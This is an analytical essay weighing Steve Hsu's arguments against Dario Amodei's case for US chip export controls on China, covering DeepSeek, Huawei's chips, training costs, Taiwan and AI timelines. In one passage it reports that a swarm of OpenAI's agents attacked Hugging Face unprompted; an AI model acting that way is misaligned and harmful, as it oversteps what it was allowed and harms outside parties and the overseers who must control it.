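# Steve Hsu's response to Dario Amodei on China and chip export controls

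## What Amodei argued, and who Hsu is

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, and Steve Hsu, a physicist and company founder, disagree about whether the United States can and should keep advanced AI chips out of China. In January 2025 Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that China's access to those chips would determine whether only the US and its allies had very powerful AI or China had it too. Hsu holds that Chinese labs have nearly caught up, that China's own chips will be good enough, and that confrontation over the technology is dangerous.

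Hsu is a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University. He has founded companies in AI and genomics, and he hosts the podcast Manifold, where he talks at length about China and technology. He makes much of his case in speech, often without naming Amodei, so on many points the two men hold opposed views of the same facts without responding to each other.

### The controls and the DeepSeek models

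Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised these export controls several times. The controls target compute, the computing power that AI developers use to build models from data (training) and to run the finished models to answer requests (inference). A country short of chips can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of the ones it has.

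Washington has revised the rules in response to Nvidia's new chips. According to Amodei, the H100, the best-known chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, has been banned from export to China since its release. The H800, a scaled-down version, was legal under the first rules until Washington banned it in October 2023. The H20, which is weaker for training but good for inference, was still legal when Amodei wrote, and he wanted it banned too.

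The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both are open-weight, meaning DeepSeek published their trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. V3 learned mainly from large amounts of text. R1 added a stage of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which taught the model to reason step by step before answering. Amodei judged that V3 came close to the best American models on some important tasks, and that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% after R1 came out. Amodei denied that DeepSeek's progress under export controls meant that the controls had failed or that chips mattered less than Washington thought.

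### The argument of January 2025

Amodei began with the scaling curve, the fairly smooth and predictable way that models become more capable as developers spend more on training. He illustrated it with invented numbers in which a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Better algorithms and hardware shift the curve, so that the same money buys a more capable model. He guessed that the curve shifts by about a factor of four each year.

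Suppose a company has $100 million to spend. After a year of falling costs, it could build the 60% model for $25 million and save the rest. Or it could spend the whole $100 million and get what would have cost $400 million a year earlier, which on Amodei's made-up curve is a model that solves about 72% of the tasks. He claimed that companies do the second, and usually raise the budget as well, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. Amodei therefore saw DeepSeek's efficiency as no reason to expect anyone to need fewer chips. He thought V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing downward trend, though how much DeepSeek actually spent is disputed.

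Amodei attributed R1 to a different cause, the newness of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Companies were still spending little on it, he argued, so going from $0.1 million to $1 million produced huge gains. For a while, several companies with a strong base model could match one another. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as everyone spent more. He also expected the export controls to make the gap in computing clusters between DeepSeek and the big American companies "grow greatly" in the next generation. Hsu's view that Chinese labs have nearly caught up contradicts Amodei's forecast that the crossover would be brief.

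The policy argument then goes like this:

1. Companies will keep putting efficiency gains into smarter models, until they reach AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things.
2. Building such AI will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely happen in 2026–2027.
3. Several US companies will certainly have that many chips.
4. Only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting them too.
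5. The controls are therefore the most important determinant of which of two worlds follows: a "unipolar" one, where only the US and its allies have such AI, or a "bipolar" one, where China has it as well.

Amodei's argument depends mostly on the claim that only controls can stop China, which assumes that China cannot make the chips at home. He addressed this assumption in a footnote, quoting his recent op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. They had written that Huawei's Ascend series, China's best AI chips, was "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's leading chip, that China might lack the production capacity to keep up with demand, and that there was no noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips outside China. Amodei concluded that Chinese chips would not compete "any time soon". This is weak support for such an important premise, and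 it is the premise Hsu attacks most directly.

Amodei discussed smuggling in more detail. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, which Amodei valued at around $1 billion. He took the mix as evidence that the controls worked. The H800s had probably shipped before the ban, the H20s were legal, and any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules. Without controls, he argued, all of DeepSeek's chips would likely have been H100s. He granted that a few tens of thousands of chips could be smuggled, since $1 billion of trade can be hidden in a large economy, but he thought $10 billion would be much harder to hide and a million chips might be hard to move at all.

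The difference in scale is a fair point. But Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, and that the controls were not the main thing driving it to innovate. So by his own account the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back much. His case for them depended on a prediction about the next stage, when frontier AI would require millions of chips. The essay also dealt only with chips that enter China, a gap that turned out to matter because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries.

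Amodei thought a bipolar world, in which the US and China had equal AI, would not necessarily stay balanced, though the two countries might deter each other. Even at parity in AI, he argued, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Combined with its large industrial base and military-strategic advantages, this might give China a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". On this reasoning, the US needs to be ahead in AI to stay level overall.

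Amodei was more tentative about the unipolar world, which he said might be temporary. But he argued that AI systems can eventually help build smarter AI systems, so a country with a head start might widen its lead and make it last. The lead would widen only if AI speeds up AI research by more than rivals gain from copying and catching up. Amodei called a lasting lead a possibility and put no probability on it.

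Amodei wrote that the goal was to keep China and other authoritarian states from military dominance, but that everyone should share in AI's benefits for science, medicine and quality of life. He did not explain how chip controls could restrict military uses without also restricting civilian ones, when the same chip can run a model for drug discovery or for weapons design. China might in principle get the benefits by using American models over the internet, but Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that since September 2025 the company has barred access from China and from majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

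### What he kept and what he changed

Amodei's central demand has not changed. In February 2025, he and Jordan Schneider discussed on the podcast ChinaTalk how the US should update the controls after R1, and whether the controls conflict with a belief that AI will help humanity broadly. In January 2026, the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger Hopper chip. Speaking at Davos, Amodei called this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

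The same month, Amodei gave a better version of the argument about Chinese chips in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. This version holds even if Huawei eventually succeeds, provided it is late. It also makes the case for controls depend heavily on his timeline, because if powerful AI takes ten years to arrive, delaying China's chips by a few years achieves much less.

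Amodei's 2025 essay was about withholding chips, but by January 2026 he also wanted to deny China chipmaking tools and data centres. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Joining would become increasingly attractive and staying outside less so, partly because members would get faster access to AI's economic benefits. Any country willing to meet the coalition's standards could eventually join. Even so, the proposal differs considerably from his 2025 footnote, in which he wrote that everyone should benefit.

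Amodei has also broadened the purpose of the controls. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he worried about what the Chinese Communist Party could do to its own citizens with AI surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons. He argued that preventing AI-enabled autocracy matters even if no country comes to dominate the others. A China with powerful AI but no prospect of military dominance would therefore have satisfied the aim he stated in 2025, but not this broader one.

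The sharpest revision in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May of that year, is that the two futures now differ in how many months American models lead. In the good scenario American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away, so China gets in 2029 or 2030 what American labs release in 2028. In the bad one Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster across its economy and military. Anthropic also warned, as the 2025 essay had not, that in a close race companies under pressure would release models without proper safety work, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

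Anthropic also had to explain why the Chinese labs were still close. In January 2025 Amodei had judged DeepSeek's V3 to be level with American models seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", while warning that such estimates are uncertain. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest that the gap had grown much. Anthropic credited Chinese talent, but also blamed access to American chips and distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. It said Chinese labs got access to the chips through smuggling and rental, and cited a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They can do this because US law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Amodei had declined to take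 a position on distillation in 2025.

These explanations may well be right, but they weaken the original claim. Enforcing the controls perfectly as written would not have stopped the renting, and no rule about chips directly stops distillation, although Anthropic argues that a lab needs a certain amount of compute to distil effectively.

At the start of 2026, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought democracies could slow only slightly, by denying chips to autocracies to gain a buffer of a few years and using that time to build AI more carefully. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. His reasons were that AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked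 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments.

In Amodei's plan, China is both a partner and a limit on how far democracies can slow down. Bauschard (2026), a critic who accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, explains in *The Race to What?* that under the plan democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei also repeated his old demand that the US sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines for making them, and that he wanted tougher action against smugglers and the remote use of data centres abroad. Two months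 later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summed up his position as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan also quotes more specific complaints from Chinese commentators. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, which gives the company a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic had in effect already answered Xiang's objection by arguing in its May paper that talks with China go best when the US is far ahead. Amodei's plan depends on this guess about how Beijing behaves under pressure.

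The plan also depends on how far ahead democracies are. If they can slow down only by as much as they lead, a lead of several months gives them at most several months to be more cautious. They would have almost no room to slow down if Hsu is right that Chinese labs have nearly caught up.

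## Hsu's case that chip controls will not hold China back

Much of Hsu's case against the controls predates Amodei's essay. General web searches turn up no direct reply to the essay, though Hsu posts often on X and may have replied there. He does not mention Amodei in any of the statements below.

### What Hsu said, and when

Hsu made his case most fully in episode 78 of Manifold, *US PRC Tech War DeepSeek AI and 6th Generation Fighters*. His guest was TP Huang, an AI engineer who follows Chinese technology closely and posts about it on X. Hsu released the episode on 30 January 2025, a day after Amodei's essay appeared, but it was not a rebuttal to the essay.

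Hsu and Huang probably recorded the AI part several days earlier. Hsu says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released its Doubao 1.5 model "in the last day or two", and Huang has just seen the DeepSeek app reach third place on an Apple chart. Neither mentions the fall in Nvidia's shares, which Amodei was already writing about. They were discussing what DeepSeek means for chip demand, so they would hardly have left the fall out if it had already happened.

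Hsu raises the position that Amodei was about to defend. He says China hawks are counting on the controls to work eventually, once Chinese labs can no longer get the best Nvidia chips, so that the US can regain a lead and hold it. He then asks Huang for his view, so most of the episode's claims about hardware are Huang's, with Hsu asking questions and agreeing.

Hsu had formed his view by November 2024, when he recorded an episode in Shanghai at the end of a three-week trip. He reported "quiet confidence" among the scientists, investors and technologists he had met. They expected China to do the AI training it needed without falling far behind, with national plans to build data centres, power them and make the chips at home. Hsu conceded that they "may not fully catch up", and that China might wait years for its own EUV machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits on the most advanced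 chips.

Hsu was claiming that China would have enough chips to keep competing in AI, which is easier to defend than claiming that its chips would match Nvidia's. His evidence is hard to assess because he said that much of what he had learned about SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was confidential. Confidence among people in an industry is also weak evidence of what the industry can make.

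### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Hsu said that before DeepSeek's releases, most Americans, including experts, thought China was a year or two behind in AI. He now thought there was "kind of no gap", because the best Chinese models were as good as the best American ones on benchmarks. He had also tried V3 and R1 and found them on par with o1 at answering questions and solving difficult problems. Huang had given V3 legal and financial documents, using prompts written for an OpenAI model, and judged its answers 90 to 95% as good as that model's.

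Hsu added that he hadn't used the models much for coding, where Amodei saw the gap. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's main model at the time, remained much better than V3 at real-world coding. Both may have been describing their own experience accurately. But coding ability matters more to Amodei's argument, because the lasting American lead he describes depends on AI that helps build better AI.

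By April 2025 Hsu had become a little more cautious. He said that if there was a gap, it was probably small and "could be something like six months or less". He also said that China's official AI champions, mostly large internet companies and prominent startups, had released models more or less at par with the West's. Hsu's estimate is not far from Amodei's seven to ten months, and the two disagree mainly over whether the gap will grow.

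Hsu's guest on Manifold in October 2025 was Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, a Beijing startup that makes open-weight models. Hsu told him that OpenAI's best performance was maybe a little better than the Chinese open models', but the gap was "not really very big". Li thought that when R1 came out, it matched o1, and that a gap had since opened between the best open and proprietary models. Li's view fits Amodei's prediction that labs would be level only briefly, although Li didn't say how large the gap was, and some Chinese models are proprietary too.

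No newer figure from Hsu has turned up in his 2026 episodes. In January his guest Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, told him that the scale of DeepSeek's success was perhaps "overstated". But later that year another guest, the investor Bohan Lou, said in *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou* that the release of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was a second DeepSeek moment.

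### The thirtyfold saving

Hsu says that DeepSeek trained its models with "maybe one thirtieth" of the compute that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic needed, and that the models cost about a thirtieth as much to run as OpenAI's best. The training claim is much weaker than the one about running costs.

DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on V3's main training run, and Hsu puts it at about $5.5 million. For that to be a thirtieth, the American model would have to have cost about $165 million. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", and that Anthropic did not use a larger or more expensive model to train it. He then works out what V3 should have cost if DeepSeek had merely kept up with the normal fall in prices:

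1. Training costs for a given quality fall about fourfold a year. DeepSeek trained V3 the best part of a year after Sonnet, so an equally good model should have cost about a quarter as much.
2. V3 is worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. A model only as good as V3 should therefore have cost half as much as Sonnet to begin with.
3. Four times two is eight, so a cost about eight times lower would be "on trend".

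Amodei gave no exact figure for Sonnet, so the result depends on what "a few" means. The table uses $5.5 million as V3's cost and shows the result for three values of "a few".

| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3's cost on Amodei's trend (÷8) | V3's cost on trend if it equalled Sonnet (÷4) | DeepSeek's actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | 3.6 times |
| $30 million | $3.75 million | $7.5 million | 5.5 times |
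| $50 million | $6.25 million | $12.5 million | 9.1 times |

On Amodei's assumptions, V3 beats the trend only if Sonnet cost more than $44 million. If V3 was as good as the American models, as Hsu believes, the factor of two no longer applies, and V3 looks somewhat better than the trend in most cases. But none of these savings is close to thirtyfold, which would amount to about two and a half years of normal progress if costs fall fourfold each year.

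The weakest number here is the fourfold fall, which is Amodei's guess. His team's 2020 estimate was 1.68 times a year. That estimate covered only better algorithms, and he thinks progress has sped up since, but a slower trend would make V3 more impressive. Amodei could also speak only for Anthropic, so Hsu's ratio might be right for OpenAI or Google if they spent far more on a comparable model. And as the head of a rival company, Amodei has an obvious reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. Even so, he knew what Sonnet had cost, and Hsu gave no source for his figure of one-thirtieth.

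Hsu's argument about running costs is stronger. Amodei's benchmark for falling prices is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and cost customers about ten times less. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1, so a thirtyfold drop would be far steeper, and Amodei's essay doesn't discuss what R1 costs to run. But outsiders mostly see prices, which can differ a lot from costs. OpenAI could charge a premium while it had few competitors in reasoning models, and DeepSeek, as Li later told Hsu, didn't have to worry about making money, so the real saving was probably large but less than thirtyfold.

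One training run is also a small part of what a lab spends. If DeepSeek did own $1 billion of Hopper chips, V3's final run cost roughly half a percent of that. Labs also use their chips for testing ideas, failed attempts and training models they haven't released. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. Hsu acknowledged that the $5.5 million covered only the core pre-training, but he still inferred from it that AI may need much less compute than people had thought.

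He applied the same reasoning to Stargate, the plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and others to spend $500 billion on data centres. If running a model costs 30 times less than expected, Hsu argued, the plans should change. He suggested it might cost 100 times less if small models trained on R1's outputs prove good enough for practical work. The backers showed no sign of adjusting, which suggested to him that they had no solid projections, and he called it all "the AI infrastructure grift".

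This is Hsu's biggest disagreement with Amodei about economics, since Amodei expects companies to put every saving into smarter models. Huang's remarks in the same conversation support Amodei's view. Huang welcomed cheap AI because people would use much more of it, and greater use takes more chips.

Efficiency gains also spread from lab to lab. DeepSeek published its methods, and Li told Hsu that both his company's GLM-4.5 and the rival model Kimi K2 had borrowed heavily from V3's design. American labs can read the same papers, and if they use the same methods with ten times the chips, they keep a tenfold advantage. DeepSeek's savings show that a lab with tens of thousands of chips could get near the frontier in January 2025, but to stay there, Chinese labs also need a growing supply of chips or a steady run of ideas that American labs lack.

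Hsu does think DeepSeek had at least one such idea. He says American labs were paying data companies large sums for solutions in which graduate students and others wrote out their reasoning, and R1 showed that reinforcement learning could do the job automatically. Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3 and thought it essentially replicated o1. Hsu heard about the purchases from companies that supply the data, but that doesn't show what OpenAI did with it. Huang wondered aloud whether OpenAI was already secretly using a similar method.

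Amodei credited DeepSeek's success to its "very talented engineers" more than to the controls. Hsu also credited talent, and dismissed the popular story that a shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to be clever. He said the work was so hard that many people in the same position would have failed. So neither man supports the common argument that the controls backfired by making Chinese researchers more efficient. But Hsu sees the talent as a reason to doubt the controls, because the US can't stop China from having good engineers.

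### Whether Huawei's chips are good enough

Amodei had dismissed Huawei's Ascend chips in a footnote, but Huang took them much more seriously. He told Hsu that Huawei could easily sell about 1.5 million AI chips to Chinese firms in 2025, and more in later years. He based this rough estimate on what one customer, ByteDance, had said it would buy. He added that the Chinese memory maker CXMT had moved to a newer generation of memory, which he thought was good enough to build the stacked memory that advanced AI chips need.

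Huang likened the Ascend 910C to Nvidia's H800. Both exchange data with other chips more slowly than the best Hopper chips do, which matters most in training, when thousands of chips work together on one model. The 910C also used an older type of memory. The comparison is still favorable to the 910C, because DeepSeek's reported stock included H800s.

Hsu guessed that if leading Chinese companies get millions of 910Cs in the next year or two, there won't be "any meaningful disadvantage". He immediately corrected himself, saying there might still be a disadvantage but it would definitely not be decisive. Huang agreed that American cloud companies would still have more chips than Chinese ones, but thought this would probably not matter much.

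Even if Huang's numbers were right, they don't quite support this. Amodei expected several American companies to have millions of chips each. Huang's 1.5 million would be spread across all of Huawei's customers in China, and the chips resembled a reduced version of a Hopper design that Nvidia was already replacing. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* includes a much more pessimistic forecast, in which China makes no chip as good as the H100 until the end of 2027, when Nvidia's newest chip would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's.

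Hsu's best example was iFlytek, a Chinese company that he believed was the first to train a model entirely on Huawei hardware. He said the model was among the world's best on benchmarks, and concluded that China could clearly keep pace with its own chips. Huang explained that iFlytek had no choice, because the US had put it on a trade blacklist years earlier. He thought the slower speed and higher power use of Ascend chips wouldn't stop anyone who had enough of them from doing the job.

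Later in 2025, Li gave Hsu a less encouraging account. He said Huawei's chips worked well for inference, at maybe 80% of the level of Nvidia's, and that some companies already used them widely. For training, he said, the chips were "not mature yet", there were not enough of them, and AI companies weren't prepared to use them even if they had been ready. Li works on products, and his company gets its computing from cloud services, so he is not an authority on Huawei's engineering. But he works at a Chinese lab, and Hsu and Huang had expected the problem he described to fade.

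Huang thought that money, more than chips, had held back DeepSeek and other small labs. Li said this was true of startups like his own, which buy the computing they can afford. But he thought that ByteDance and Alibaba, which have the money, still could not "do whatever they want". If so, the controls hurt the richest companies most, and those are the Chinese companies most likely to build the enormous clusters that worry Amodei.

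Hsu also expected help from the state to provide plenty of compute. DeepSeek's founder had just met China's premier, and Hsu found it very plausible that the company would no longer face limits on resources. He had discussed data centre planning with senior people in China, and said that government and companies were working together to make sure that a lack of compute didn't leave the country far behind. Huang mentioned very large public data centres being built under a national programme. Li was more cautious, and said that DeepSeek had the strongest government backing of any lab, "but not infinite resources because we don't have infinite sources here". He thought DeepSeek, like Z.ai, was short of chips and was making up for this with better algorithms and data.

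Publishing their models helps Chinese labs win foreign users while using fewer of their own chips. Huang pointed out that American companies host DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own hardware, so much of the inference happens in the US. But this doesn't help the labs train their next models, or help with uses that China would want to keep at home.

### Whether the controls help China's chipmakers

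In Shanghai in 2024, Hsu called the Biden administration's chip policy "very stupid" and, citing many people he had met, said it had only helped Chinese companies. He had discussed this idea with Huang in an earlier Manifold episode, *Huawei and the US-China Chip War*, which has a chapter on how US sanctions "solved the coordination problem" for China's semiconductor companies.

Hsu describes the mechanism only briefly, but the details are easy to infer. A company that can buy the best foreign chip has little reason to try a worse Chinese one, and a chip factory that can buy foreign tools has little reason to help a local toolmaker improve. Each would be better off if all the others switched, but none wants to go first. When Washington cuts off the foreign supply, or looks likely to, they all have to switch together. Chinese suppliers then get the orders and practical experience they had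 lacked.

iFlytek's forced move to Ascend chips fits this account. So does Li's remark that Chinese companies offering inference now design chips jointly with Huawei. But the same controls also keep advanced tools out of Chinese factories, and Hsu himself expected China to go without an EUV machine for years. To show that the policy has "only" helped, he would have to show that the extra orders outweigh the missing machines, and he doesn't try. He also reported a widespread belief in China that its companies will eventually make anything that comes out of a factory. If that is right, the controls may have brought forward something that was going to happen anyway.

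Huang told Hsu that cutting China off completely was "probably too late", since Chinese companies had already had three or four years to adjust, but that the same rules might have worked in 2020 or 2021. This is in tension with Hsu's argument. If an earlier, stricter ban would have hurt China badly, controls can do more than strengthen its industry, and the American mistake was introducing them gradually.

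The controls could reduce China's compute now but strengthen its chip industry later. Which effect matters more depends on when very powerful AI arrives. Hsu recognized this in 2024, when he accused Washington of trying to "kneecap" China because it believed human-level AI was just around the corner. He thought that belief was mistaken, since events didn't seem to be going that way.

Hsu has since sounded less sure that human-level AI is far off. In the October 2025 episode he told Li that specialised models were close to making significant contributions to theoretical physics, his own field. In early 2026 he was filming a documentary about the San Francisco Bay Area "in the last days before AGI", according to Manifold's episode notes, though that phrase may be partly a tagline. But if Hsu now thinks human-level AI is close, his 2024 objection to the timing of the controls is much weaker,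 because a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s would come too late to affect who reaches it first.

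## Hsu on the cost of confrontation

Hsu considers the rivalry between the United States and China, of which chip controls are one part, the most important thing in human affairs for the next twenty years or so. Speaking from Shanghai in November 2024, he said it "could end the world if we have World War III." He ranked this contest between two potential hegemons in weapons, semiconductors, AI and genetic engineering above the war in Gaza and even a possible American war with Iran.

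Hsu doesn't say that export controls would cause such a war, and he has not set out the costs of confrontation as a single argument. But his remarks between late 2024 and spring 2026 fit together roughly like this:

1. The US and China will compete in every field for about twenty years, and the competition could end in a world war.
2. The US is already in a weak military position near Taiwan, and attacking mainland China would risk nuclear war.
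3. Economic pressure will hurt China without stopping its rise, and will hurt the US too.
4. Export controls won't keep Chinese AI far behind.
5. Trying to hold China down makes its leaders more hostile and less willing to cooperate on dangerous AI.
6. The US is therefore taking a large risk for a lead it can't keep.

Hsu himself argues for the first four claims. The conclusion and the claim about hostility are additions needed to complete the argument. He has described how some Chinese nationalists see American pressure, but he did not present that view as his own.

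### The military balance near Taiwan

Most of what Hsu says about the military balance comes from the second part of his January 2025 episode with TP Huang, which they recorded a few weeks before the part about DeepSeek. In December 2024, two large, stealthy Chinese fighters flew in public for the first time. Huang told Hsu they would probably enter service in 2031 or 2032, five or six years before an American equivalent. He thought the larger one, the J-36, could fight about 3,000 kilometres from its base, far enough to reach the American base on Guam. Huang, who called himself an amateur, based his estimates on photographs and the timetables of earlier Chinese jets.

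Hsu's own argument rests more on China's anti-ship missiles than on the jets. He thought the missiles could probably already keep American forces out of the Western Pacific, and that Washington had spent years refusing to believe they worked. Crews can repair a runway and reopen an air base, but one hit from a hypersonic missile would probably force a ship to leave the fight. To defend Taiwan, the US would have to bring carriers within range of those missiles, or fly F-35s a long way from bases in countries such as Japan. He called this position "very, very tenuous".

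The US could instead bomb air bases on the Chinese mainland, as Pentagon strategists once planned. Hsu thought that would be crazy. He said the US had not dared to attack bases in Russia, which he considered weaker than China, and that China might drop a nuclear weapon on Guam "just to show you they mean business".

Hsu has nonetheless long said that the US should shift its attention to Asia, where he sees the real threat to American dominance. He suggested modernising the Pershing II, a Cold War missile, and putting it on remote islands in the Philippines and Japan. The missiles would threaten Chinese ships as Chinese missiles threaten American ones, and might help Taiwan negotiate better terms with Beijing. But he framed the question as what to do if you are not willing to "bet the future of the whole human species" on keeping Taiwan separate from the mainland.

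Huang doubted that the launchers would survive for long, and said that China would invade if the US put such missiles on Taiwan itself. Hsu accepted that it might. This is the closest he comes to saying that trying to hold China back could start a war, but missiles on Taiwan would threaten China far more directly than a ban on selling chips does.

Hsu seemed to worry more about misjudgement. Deterrence works only if each side can judge the other's strength, and he thought American leaders would dismiss almost any Chinese advance as fake, useless or stolen. He wanted a response like the one to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, when the US spent heavily on university science and made school mathematics harder, but he saw no sign of one. If Hsu is right about this, much of the danger comes from American overconfidence, which lifting the chip controls would not reduce.

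Hsu returned to these themes during the Iran war of 2026. In an April episode, he discussed what the war had revealed about missiles and drones, and what that implied for a US–China conflict in the Western Pacific. One chapter of the episode is titled "Why Missile Defense Fails". Another episode from that year, *Iran, AI, and the Third World War*, covers missile stockpiles, Chinese AI and nuclear war.

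### What tariffs cost each side

Hsu has discussed the economic costs of confrontation mainly in relation to President Trump's tariffs. In April 2025, he said that exports to the US made up 2 to 3% of China's GDP, and that China would lose 1 or 2% of GDP if tariffs eliminated half of them (1 to 1.5% by his own figures). China's economy had grown by about 5% the year before, so he expected the loss to be painful, especially for factory owners, but not to threaten the economy as a whole.

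This estimate leaves out the indirect effects, which Hsu admitted were hard to work out. Chinese consumers were already gloomy after a property bubble collapsed, and he thought a trade war might derail their recovery. He also pointed to bad debts left over from real estate. So the damage could well exceed 2%, although it would have to be several times larger to stop China's rise.

Hsu expected quite a lot of inflation in the US. He thought voters might turn against Trump's party at the midterms, or Congress might take back control of tariffs. He didn't object to the goal of bringing factories home, and he thought a policymaker could reasonably use tariffs to do it. But he thought rebuilding an industry takes much longer than any American government can count on keeping its tariffs.

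That objection is much weaker against chip controls. Tariffs have to last until companies have built factories and trained workers, whereas the controls, by Amodei's account, have to last only until very powerful AI arrives. The controls also cost voters little, because they reduce sales for Nvidia and the toolmakers rather than raise prices for Walmart shoppers. Hsu doesn't estimate what the controls cost the American economy.

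Hsu did see a diplomatic risk. He said that if Washington alienated Europe, European countries might move closer to China and get some of its technology in return. Spain, for example, could end up with its own battery industry. That would be a problem for Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the coalition could not deny them to China without Dutch help.

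### Whether AI can make up for industry

Amodei can reply to the charge that pursuing a lead is reckless by arguing that parity in AI would be dangerous too, because China's industrial strength would then put it ahead militarily. Hsu's own views support the premise about industry. In his Shanghai episode, he estimated that China's economy was already one and a half to two times the size of America's, adjusting for prices and giving more weight to physical production. This measure is generous to China, but production is the part of an economy that matters most in a long war. Huang also expected the new Chinese fighters to carry processors to run AI models that control drones, which would be the sort of military use Amodei fears.

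Amodei wants the US to lead in AI because China is so strong in industry, but Hsu thinks a lead in AI won't make up for weak industry any time soon. In January 2026 he told Dan Wang that the US was close to spending 2% of its GDP on data centres, chips and training models. He did not think this would close the gap with China in industrial robots, automated ports or car factories, "at least for a while".

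If Hsu is right, Amodei also has less reason to fear parity. If AI takes many years to lead to more ships and missiles, equal AI wouldn't give China much extra military power in the meantime. China would still be strong around Taiwan, but for the same reasons as today, which chip controls don't affect. Amodei's argument depends on AI changing the military balance quickly, which is more plausible for cyberattacks, where the weapon is software, than for shipbuilding.

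Nuclear weapons also limit what a stronger China could do. Hsu told Huang that even if a nuclear-armed country such as India fell far behind in conventional forces, its enemy could push it only so far, since nobody wants to lose a city. The same reasoning applies to the US. If China became militarily superior, the US might lose its position in Asia, and Taiwan its independence, without the American mainland becoming defenceless. This would change if AI made it possible to disable a nuclear arsenal, which Hsu does not discuss.

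### Whether a short lead is worth having

Hsu says little about whether a lasting American lead would be a good thing. He came closest in the conversation with Wang, where he mentioned Amodei by name. Hsu had been listening to Amodei at Davos, and summed up Amodei's case against selling China Nvidia chips as "if they get AI first, it's game over for the whole planet". He contrasted this with the hope that China will become a normal country once it has fully recovered from a few bad centuries, and said he didn't know which was more plausible.

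This concession matters because American pressure could prolong the hostility of China's rulers if they would otherwise relax once they felt secure, whereas it adds little to the danger if they will remain hostile whatever the US does. Hsu said some of his more nationalist listeners believe the US tried to crush China as soon as it started to make more advanced products. They see this as a third world war already under way, fought by subtler means, and think China can loosen up only after it has won. Wang found their suspicion reasonable, given how Washington had used China's dependence on semiconductors. But he thought the Communist Party's leaders were so used to seeing life as a struggle against the West that they would never relax, even if the West became weak.

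Alvin Graylin, a former executive of the electronics company HTC, argued independently of Hsu in 2026 that denying China technology can do more harm than the threat it is meant to remove. This is possible, but how likely it is depends on how much extra hostility the controls cause and what the US gains from them.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance that the controls put the US ahead when powerful AI arrives, and *B* the benefit of being ahead. Let *q* be the amount by which the controls raise the chance of a major war, and *W* the harm of such a war. Leaving everything else aside, the controls are worth having if *pB* is greater than *qW*. If *p* is 20% and a war would be ten times as bad as a lead would be good, the controls are worth having as long as they raise the chance of war by less than two percentage points.

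These numbers are invented, and neither man offers real ones. But the model shows that even a two-year lead could be very valuable if powerful AI arrived during it, so Hsu can't reach his conclusion just by arguing that China will catch up.

The two men's timelines therefore matter a lot. In January 2026 Hsu guessed that AI was five or ten years away from improving itself faster than human engineers could follow, and he gave Amodei's range as one to five years. If China is several years behind in making frontier chips, as Amodei says, the American advantage would cover much of Amodei's range but could run out before Hsu's five or ten years have passed. The speed-up in AI research that Amodei reported in September is evidence for the earlier dates.

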